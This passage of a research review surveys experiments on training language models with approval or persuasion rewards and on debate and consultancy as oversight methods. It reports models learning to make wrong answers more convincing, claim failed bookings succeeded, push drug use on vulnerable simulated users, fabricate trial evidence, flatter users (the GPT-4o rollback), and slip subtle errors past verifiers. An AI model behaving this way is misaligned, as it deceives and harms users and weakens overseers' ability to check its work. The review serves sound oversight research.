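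Chandna and colleagues argue that the original finding looks fragile whether the hacking disappeared because of the switch to Llama 3.1 or because of the new prompts. In the first case the effect may not extend to other models, and in the second it doesn't survive slightly more realistic prompts. This would be a good argument if the hacking had really disappeared, but whether it did depends on how hacking is defined.

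Their definition is narrower than the usual one, which also covers a reward that rises while correctness stays the same. The critics don't describe the ablation's reward separately, but they say that their graphs, which include this run, have reward scales too different to compare and show only that the reward increased. If that holds for the ablation, its reward rose while its accuracy stayed near 50%. Wen and colleagues warned about essentially this pattern, since they reported that correctness barely moved, and the fall in the original run was only about two percentage points. When a policy is mostly guessing, it means very little whether its accuracy ends slightly above or below where it started.

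The ablation fits another reading at least as well as the critics' own: when neither the policy nor the reward model can check the answer, training increases the reward without increasing accuracy, including with a newer model. The ablation doesn't show whether the arguments became more convincing to people, because no person judged them.

The new prompts may also have mattered more than the critics acknowledge. The reward model's prompt states that a fact checker has compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the policy's prompt includes a warning that it will lose points for unverified quotations. Inventing quotations was one of the original model's main ways of persuading readers, and this check exposes it directly. If the ablation kept the check, as its description suggests, its reward model had no access to the story but still had some information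 about which evidence was real. An ablation that removed only the quotation check would help show how much the check mattered.

### Cut-off prompts and programs

The code for the programming task had similar limits, with less drastic effects. It allowed 384 tokens for the problem description and another 384 for the program. Chandna and colleagues found that about 30% of the descriptions were too long and lost their endings (they give about 35% in their summary). Some reference solutions also exceeded their limit. Wen and colleagues did not publish the code for the first stage of training, so Chandna and colleagues could not tell whether the starting model had learned from programs that had been cut off.

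They suggest two ways these limits could have made the programs harder to read. A program that runs past the limit will usually fail its tests, so training may have favoured dense code. And a model given only part of the problem may add extra branches to cover cases that the missing text might have mentioned. Both explanations are plausible, but the critics didn't test them. They write that they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect on this task.

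The original control gives a better reason to doubt that the length limits explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing all the tests instead of only the two simplest, the false positive rate increased much less. The length limits were presumably the same in both cases. If so, they can't account for the difference, and the weakness of the two-test reward remains the best explanation. Wen and colleagues described that reward in the paper and explained why they chose it.

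The researchers could also run a quick check by dividing the existing human verdicts according to whether the problem had fitted into 384 tokens. If evaluators accepted more wrong programs after training even on the problems that fitted, missing text in the prompts could not explain that increase. Testing the effect of the limit on the program's own length would require a new training run.

### The reply from Wen and colleagues

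Chandna and colleagues contacted the first author in late 2024 and again in June 2025. The two groups could not agree on how to interpret the results, so the critics included a reply from Wen and colleagues in the LessWrong post. The conference version does not include the reply.

Much of the reply is about intent. The critics had argued that the experiment belonged with studies of "intended sophistry" because its training practically pushed the model towards deception. Wen and colleagues answer that they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They deliberately built flaws into the rewards to simulate flawed supervision. But they argue that a reward the model can exploit doesn't make the exploitation intentional, because otherwise training on any model of human preferences would count. They also say that intent is a matter of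 degree, and they call the experiment a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology for a system that researchers create to study a problem.

On the shortened stories, they reply that software for this kind of training, such as the open-source library trlx, commonly truncates text. They agree that the leading AI companies may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but think many other companies may not.

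They defend withholding the story from the reward model as realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long article every time a model answers a question about it. The first author also compared the design to other work on information asymmetry, telling the critics that the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues had no access to the full story either.

The critics answer that none of this appears in the paper, so the choices look like bugs rather than deliberate design. They also point out that the judges in the debate study followed debates or consultancies and had a tool that showed them which quotations were genuine, while the reward models in the 2024 experiment had neither aid.

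The complaint about disclosure needs qualifying, because an appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, but not the passage. A very careful reader could have taken the table literally, but most would have assumed it was abbreviated, because it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it.

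The critics have the better case on realism. Judging answers in a hurry is different from judging them without the text. In the original study, people who had three minutes and the passage were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time on the starting model's answers, which is better than guessing. A reward model that received the passage and imitated their verdicts would have learned at least a little about correctness. Truncation is common, but cutting an occasional overlong input is very different from removing the decisive evidence from almost seven questions in eight.

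Wen and colleagues have a point about intent, since calling the result intended implies that someone wanted the model to deceive people, and there is no sign of that. But their description of the training is a problem. The paper calls it "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts it with studies whose rewards other researchers had made easy to exploit. One commenter on LessWrong observed that later papers cite the experiment as a natural example of misalignment, not as a model organism, and that the commenter hadn't understood it as a model organism either. In the commenter's view, the experiment shows only that a badly built version of RLHF might produce a misleading model. The commenter also had the AI model Fable 5 search the code for further bugs. It found the truncation again, along with a few possible errors in the reinforcement learning algorithm, which the commenter had not checked.

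### The human results after the critique

The results from the human evaluators remain valid despite the faults in the training. The evaluators had the passage, and Wen and colleagues scored their verdicts against the known right answers. The evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn, from a reward that does not measure correctness, to write wrong answers that people find more convincing. This result was not certain in advance, because the evaluators could consult the passage, which the reward model lacked, and arguments that fooled the reward model might well have failed to persuade them.

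The reading results don't support the further claim that a standard pipeline has this effect, and the 24-point rise in false positives is not a reliable estimate for commercial models. Chandna and colleagues think the faults probably inflated the effect considerably, which is likely for the reading task. The programming result is better supported, but it is based on ten evaluators and a reward that didn't use human ratings.

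The repaired pipeline could also still teach a model to mislead evaluators. The critics find the disappearance of reward hacking reassuring because they argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people. But the reward hacking they looked for involves a fall in accuracy, and wrong answers can become more convincing while accuracy improves. The repaired model still got 28% of its questions wrong. Training had favoured high-scoring answers whether they were right or wrong, so the remaining errors may be unusually persuasive.

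The quotation check discourages invented evidence, which a reader could catch by searching the passage. But it may also push the model towards real quotations that only seem to support its answer, which are harder to catch.

To measure this, researchers would have to show people wrong answers that the repaired model gave before and after training, and compare how many they accept. This is feasible, since the original reading study used 35 readers and 250 questions per comparison. Nobody appears to have done it or repeated the human part of the original experiment in any other form.

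## Other experiments that trained models on approval

Several other teams have trained models on some form of approval, and most found that the models became more misleading. However, the approval usually came from a language model simulating a person, and the researchers scored only what the trained model wrote. Only two of these experiments tested whether the trained model's answers misled human readers.

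### Shoppers who regretted their purchases

In one of the two experiments, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as assistants in an imaginary online shop. In each scenario, a customer chooses among three products and has a requirement, such as an 8K screen. The assistant has a table of the products' features, with some entries unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about everything else.

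The training feedback came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model simulated the customer and chose the preferred one of two conversations, and training for each task used 10,000 of these comparisons. Liang and colleagues call this RLHF, but strictly speaking it is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

They also scored each purchase against the table. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. During training, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while this score, the "true utility", fell. For Llama-2-7B, it ended below zero, so on average the customers would have done better to buy nothing. Satisfaction and utility also diverged when the assistants recommended restaurants or online courses.

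Liang and colleagues blame the timing of the feedback. A customer who rates the assistant at the end of the conversation is rating how they expect the product to turn out, and the assistant can inflate that expectation. So they trained other assistants with a method they call hindsight simulation, in which the simulated customer gave a rating after learning how the purchase had turned out. A false claim about the screen then does not raise the assistant's rating, and satisfaction and utility rose together.

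A study of 200 people recruited online tested both kinds of training. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with hindsight. Participants chose questions from a short menu, read the model's pre-written answers, and decided whether to buy a product. They all rated the service from 1 to 5, and then the buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

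| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were about equally happy with the two assistants. The first assistant's rating fell by more than a point after buyers learned what they had actually bought. They had received no other new information, so this is good evidence that the assistant had misled real people.

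The experiment is weaker evidence that training on approval caused the harm, because no participant used the model as it was before training. The hindsight group helps, because the same model did much less harm after training on different feedback. The assistants' answers also covered only ten scenarios, so the number of participants makes the result look more general than it is.

The shoppers couldn't check the answers either, because they couldn't see the features. They had little choice but to believe the assistant, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage in front of them. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce false claims, but not that it makes those claims harder to detect when someone checks them.

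### What the shopping assistants wrote

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reused the trained models from the shopping study and made the missing comparison with the untrained model, though only for the text. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth.

In some cases the assistant's table listed the cheapest product as having the feature the customer wanted, in others it listed the product as lacking the feature, and in the rest it didn't specify. A language model then classified what the assistant had told the customer. For Llama-3-8B, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows.

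| What the table listed | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained assistant recommended the product's features almost regardless of the facts. A lack of information probably doesn't explain this, because the correct information was in its prompt. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model may not have detected that its programs were wrong.

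The researchers also tried to measure whether the model's claims followed its own beliefs. They estimated a belief from the probabilities the model gave to the options in a multiple-choice question, then calculated its correlation with the model's claims. Their "Bullshit Index" is one minus the absolute value of that correlation, so it is 0 when claims depend entirely on beliefs and 1 when they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it. This is plausible, although the "belief" is just the model's answer to a differently worded question.

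Next, they counted four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric sounds good but has no content, and weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. Paltering means saying something true in order to mislead, usually by leaving out what matters. Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence. In the shop, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric rose by 39.8%, weasel words by 26.8%, paltering by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. (The paper writes these as percentages but appears to mean percentage points.)

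The increases were much smaller outside the shop setting, at 8 to 10 points on a test with 100 other assistant roles and 4 to 10 points on political questions. So some of the behavior carried over to other subjects, but most of it seems to have been specific to selling products.

These counts describe the models' text and don't measure whether it misled anyone. An AI judge, o3-mini, applied the labels. When Liang and colleagues also had people label some of the answers, those people hardly agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority of people 70% to 90% of the time, so its labels weren't arbitrary, but whether an answer counts as paltering is clearly a matter of opinion. The figures for false claims about a listed feature are much more reliable.

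Paltering, which can mislead customers without stating anything false, also became more harmful to them. With the other three kinds of language held fixed, it lowered the utility of a decision by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. After training, it lowered utility more than unverified claims did.

### When training increases agreement with a mistake

A model can win people's approval by agreeing with them even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues report that an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. They add that most evidence linking RLHF to sycophancy is observational, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the learned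 reward from that of the optimisation.

Their own contribution is an exact condition for when optimisation makes agreement more common. Suppose a user's prompt contains a mistake, and a share p of the starting model's answers agree with it while the rest correct it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones, with β again the weight on the penalty for drift. Under the exponential reweighting described earlier, the share of agreeing answers changes by

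$$\Delta p \;=\; \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

So agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Training has little effect on questions where the starting model almost always corrects the mistake, because the factor p(1−p) is close to zero there.

When β is large, the pressure is gentle, and training increases the share of agreeing answers if they earn a higher reward on average. Under stronger pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase that share even if the average is lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.4 and the other 10% score 1.0, for an average of 0.46. If half of the starting model's answers agree, training with β = 1 lowers that share slightly, to 49.5%, but training with β = 0.25 raises it to 57%, and with β = 0.1 to 94%. A developer who saw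 sycophancy fall under gentle training could therefore wrongly expect it to keep falling under stronger training.

The reward gap comes from the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer are positive on average across pairs of the two. Raters can prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs without producing this gap, because a few strong preferences for the correcting answer can outweigh many weak preferences for the agreeing one.

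Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models have this bias, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others.

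Optimisation made the model less sycophantic on most of these prompts. The experiment also involved no users. In real use, a sycophantic answer confirms a false belief the user already holds, which is a slightly different harm from persuading someone of a new one.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because a rater who shares the prompt's mistake will tend to favour answers that agree with it. They did not test this. In chat products, the person rating a reply is usually the one who wrote the prompt.

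### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

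OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model before release, and some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were vague and more about tone and style than sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

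The trial with users was a weak safeguard against this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the new reward had trained the model to obtain. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to get good ratings. The testers' impressions were less precise but came from a separate source.

Unlike the simulated studies, this case involved real users' ratings and a major commercial model, but it wasn't an experiment. OpenAI made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also did not report whether users came to believe anything false.

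### Users who reward harmful answers

A few months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to show how training on users' ratings could go wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Another copy of the same model played most of these users, and GPT-4o-mini played the rest. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from ratings of single answers, so users don't have to compare two.

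In one task, the assistant books a ticket with a tool that fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to keep asking questions as if nothing had gone wrong. In other tasks, it encouraged drug use or violence, left out the drawbacks of a harmful choice, and agreed with extreme political views. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of the tasks. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

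Williams and colleagues accept that few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so they repeated the therapy task with only 2% of users doing so. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when these users were not described as gullible.

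A policy can respond differently to different prompts, so sensible ratings from most users do not protect the minority if the model can tell the groups apart. Paid raters are less exposed to such targeting because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. The 2% result is therefore more relevant to chat products than to the RLHF with paid raters that Wen and colleagues had in mind.

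The researchers tried two fixes, and neither fully worked. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data had mixed results. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about the ticket but instead nudged users away from booking, which is harder to notice. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity couldn't distinguish the trained model from the original.

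Williams and colleagues didn't test any of this on real users, which they say would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like this. That seems reasonable for the general risk, but it gives little indication of how often a deployed model would find such users, or whether they would believe it.

### Models trained only to change a belief

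In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded a model for changing what its listener believed, instead of for approval of its answer. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, acted as prosecutor and had a list of the evidence. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as juror and could not see the list. After each of three arguments, the juror gave its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small amount for using the right format.

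The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. Even so, with a "stubborn" juror who began at a 10% chance of conviction, the average number of fabricated claims (evidence not on the list) rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. Over the same training, the 4B model went from raising the juror's probability by 49 percentage points to raising it by 86. The trained model fabricated evidence in nearly all trials with the stubborn juror and in 73% of trials with a neutral juror who began at 50%. Fabrication also increased in two tasks that the models had not trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

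The listeners in this study were all simulated, and Wei and colleagues warn that real people may respond differently. The same model that played the juror also counted the fabrications, presumably with access to the evidence list. So the juror probably missed them more because of the information it was given than because of limited ability.

This training is close to consultancy with a trained adviser. The prosecutor always argues for guilt, and truth has no direct effect on its reward. People rating answers in RLHF are at least trying to reward the right ones, so the study is best read as an extreme case. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not favor them over invented evidence.

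Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes. When the researchers asked the models whether their fabricated claims were true, later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same fabrications, and all versions did worse when asked in the middle of a trial. Wei and colleagues then trained the models to detect fabrications almost perfectly, but the models' use of misleading and coercive tactics hardly changed. Directly penalising those tactics cut their use by more than half, but the models' gains in persuasion were also much smaller.

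### Solutions that people could and could not check

The second experiment with human readers used school mathematics, and its training involved no human ratings. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to solve word problems with known answers. They wanted to know whether people with little time could still tell right solutions from wrong ones.

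The researchers began by rewarding a model only for correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of working through each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected about 16,000 judgments after excluding four people who seemed to be guessing. The contractors were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions than on the starting model's, especially for problems that the model couldn't solve reliably.

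This complicates the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which rewarding correct programs made evaluators' confidence more accurate. A reward for correctness encourages neither deception nor clarity. Kirchner and colleagues report the contractors' overall accuracy, so part of the decline may come from correct solutions that contractors rejected because they couldn't follow them.

To keep solutions easy to check, the researchers set up a game between a "prover", which writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier", which scores them. The verifier first learns from the known answers to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trains in two roles, both rewarded for solutions that the verifier finds convincing. The helpful prover's solutions must also be correct, and the sneaky prover's must be wrong. In the next round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture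 that includes these solutions, and the prover starts again.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier, while people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax".

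The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. One of its later solutions calculates how much paint is needed for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. Its only error is to give 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and each person's share of the cost comes out at $100 instead of $75.

People became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study of ten people who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed because practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice should have made people more accurate, so fatigue is the more serious concern. The prompt also told the sneaky prover to insert a subtle flaw, so this is what Wen and colleagues call intended sophistry.

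The same pilot included a version closer to RLHF, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, whether or not its solution was correct. The researchers continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds. But the prover trained against a different verifier in each round and was heavily optimised by the end of every round. Testing whether optimising the score made wrong solutions more convincing would require comparing people's judgments of the same prover before and after training.

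## Debate and consultancy when the judge cannot read the source

Most studies of debate and consultancy focus on the judge and leave out training. The main experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and later tests use stronger models. The main experiments found that judges were easier to mislead when they heard one adviser instead of two, although the first two studies found no benefit from hearing both sides. An AI judge became less accurate when researchers selected the single adviser's most persuasive arguments.

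### Two studies in which arguments did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to a QuALITY question. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

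The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They had 90 seconds with the full story, enough time to search it but not to read it. Each worker alternated between three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with both sides' quotations and arguments.

On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments built on them did not improve it further. In a later survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, in some cases because they had found them too misleading. Ignoring them made no significant difference to accuracy.

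Those writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second round in which ten writers attacked the existing arguments. The researchers kept the better half of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgment and let them decline to answer.

After reading the arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% when they saw only the quotations. The researchers then changed the scoring so that answering was worthwhile only when a judge was at least 75% sure. Judges declined to answer more often, and the error rate was about 13% with or without the arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

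These judges could consult the story, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators could. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments and so paid the arguments little attention. The two studies may therefore show little about what happens when a judge must rely on the advisers.

### Student debaters before a judge who could not see the story

In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, who could question the advisers and decide when to stop. The 19 participants, who included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team, served as both judges and advisers. In a debate, each side could write 750 characters per round, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software had confirmed. A consultant's limits were twice as high, so that judges could see the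 same amount of text in both formats.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04). The consultancies started months after the debates, and some participants had changed by then, but the difference is still narrowly significant after adjusting for who was judging (p = 0.049).

When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. They argued for the wrong answer in about half of the 96 consultancies, so the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points in either direction.

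The judges' confidence made these errors worse. A judge who put probability p on the right answer scored log₂(p), minus 0.05 for each extra round they requested. Declaring the answers equally likely at the start would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies, which is worse than that baseline. The penalty for extra rounds averaged at most about 0.2, so it could explain most of the gap between −1.24 and −1, but not the rest of the lost points. Confident mistakes probably account for most of those, because a judge who is 95% sure of a wrong answer scores −4.3.

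Judges also differed in skill. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in every one, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. In the statistical model, judges differed most when the consultant was an AI.

With GPT-4 as the adviser, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. The AI consultant was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can tell from a clumsy lie which side the consultant is on, while an honest consultant leaves them in doubt. GPT-4 also used only 169 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 402 for human consultants, and about a quarter of its quoted text repeated earlier quotations.

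Consultancy looks safer than it is when the consultant is a weak liar. Judges did better against GPT-4 than against people because GPT-4 was worse at deceiving them, and that advantage would shrink as models improved.

### GPT-4 Turbo with checked quotations

The next study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used a stronger model and put more effort into making it persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo served as both debater and consultant before human judges. When it had to defend a wrong answer, it often conceded, even when told not to, so the researchers repeatedly rewrote their prompts to make this rarer. They attribute these concessions to RLHF, which encourages honesty.

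Advisers marked each quotation they used as evidence, and a software tool searched the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Judges saw matching quotations in green and the others in yellow, with advice to trust only the green ones. The tool could confirm that the words appeared in the story, but not who had spoken them or what came next.

The researchers also limited the length of arguments, because AI judges tended to favour longer ones. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words in total from the advisers. A debater could write 150 words per round, and a consultant, who had no opponent, could write 300.

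Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers as human judges through Pareto, a company that supplies annotators, and paid them $35 an hour. The judges practised for a week on easy questions, with the answers revealed afterwards, and then for a week on hard questions without feedback. The researchers kept 21, dropping those who disagreed most with the others or gave poor explanations. They did not select for accuracy, since the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. The remaining judges also trained in giving realistic confidence levels before the 47-question main test.

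| Advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two options. The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is only a rough baseline. Consultancy helped on average even though half the consultants argued for the wrong answer. With consultancy, the AI judge gained much less and did barely better than guessing.

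Some judges questioned the advisers, and others read a finished transcript. Questioning made no difference to accuracy in debates. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear when judges only read transcripts (p = 0.001) and borderline when they asked questions (p = 0.048).

In a separate test, AI judges reached more accurate verdicts after longer consultancies, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer became less convincing over successive rounds. This is evidence against Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' suspicion that conversation mainly gives a dishonest adviser more room to manipulate.

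As in the student experiment, some judges were more accurate than others. Their accuracy varied most when the consultant defended a wrong answer. When the consultant defended the right answer, it varied about as little as in debates.

### Selecting the most persuasive argument

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens to a judge's accuracy when the advisers become more persuasive. They used a method called best-of-N sampling:

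1. The adviser writes several versions of its next argument, up to 32 in some tests.
2. Another model, which cannot see the story, reads each version and estimates how likely it would be to choose the adviser's answer.
3. The version with the highest estimate goes into the transcript, and the others are thrown away.
4. After the last round, a judge who also cannot see the story chooses an answer, and the researchers compare it with the ground truth.

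Both sides in a debate select their arguments this way. The opponent's next argument does not exist yet when the versions are scored, so the scoring model gets a placeholder containing only the claim that the opponent is right.

The AI judge became less accurate in consultancy as the consultant chose from more versions, but more accurate in debate as the debaters grew more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the consultancy result as judges agreeing more with stronger consultants, and discusses what this means for people who rely on one adviser.

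The arithmetic of consultancy helps explain the decline. Let a be the share of right consultants whom the judge believes, and b the share of wrong consultants whom the judge believes. Since half the consultants are right,

$$\text{accuracy} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-b) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a-b).$$

The consultant's overall success rate is (a + b)/2, where a is its success rate when arguing for the correct answer and b is its success rate when arguing for the wrong one. Greater success reduces the judge's accuracy whenever b rises more than a does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selection raises a from 90% to 95% and b from 60% to 80%. The consultant's overall success rate rises from 75% to 87.5%, and the judge's accuracy falls from 65% to 57.5%. A consultant who always convinced the judge would bring accuracy down to 50%.

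Khan and colleagues found that selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. They suggest that the model was already good at defending right answers, so it had more room to improve at defending wrong ones, partly by trying deceptive approaches it would not usually use.

In debate, a model that makes a stronger case for the wrong answer also faces a stronger case for the right one. Models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. The scoring model also rated arguments for the wrong answer lower over successive rounds, presumably because the opponent had by then quoted evidence against them.

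Accuracy falls partly because the rules require half the consultants to be wrong. If the consultant in the invented example were right 90% of the time, the same changes in a and b would raise the judge's accuracy from 85% to 87.5%, but the judge would go from believing 60% of the wrong answers to believing 80%. For a model that is usually right, the false positive rate is therefore a better guide than accuracy to the danger of the judge believing wrong answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) makes the related criticism that a judge's accuracy in consultancy depends on an assumption about how often the consultant argues for the truth. It proposes measuring how much more an adviser gains by defending the true answer than the false one, which is close to the gap between a and b.

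Best-of-N sampling is not RLHF, because it selects among a model's outputs without changing its weights. Both methods favour arguments that a stand-in for the judge rates as convincing, so selection can preview what training might do and requires less compute. But it can only choose among arguments the model already writes, while training can shift the model towards strategies that would hardly ever appear in 32 attempts. Researchers have since trained debaters and consultants, and those results are more direct evidence.

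The scoring model and the main judge were also both GPT-4 Turbo, so some of the selected arguments may have succeeded because of that model's particular biases. The debate result held with two other judges, but it was weaker when a different version of GPT-4 selected the arguments.

In a smaller test, human judges heard arguments from Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, which AI judges had found less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo. People judged these debates less accurately than those with GPT-4 Turbo. In consultancies, their accuracy depended less on whether the consultant argued for the right answer, so the weaker models were less able to mislead them. Both findings fit the pattern, but this evidence is less direct because the models differed in much more than persuasiveness and the questions were different too.

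### How true quotations misled judges

Human judges in the main test gave 161 wrong verdicts out of 953. They were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. For each mistake, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story.

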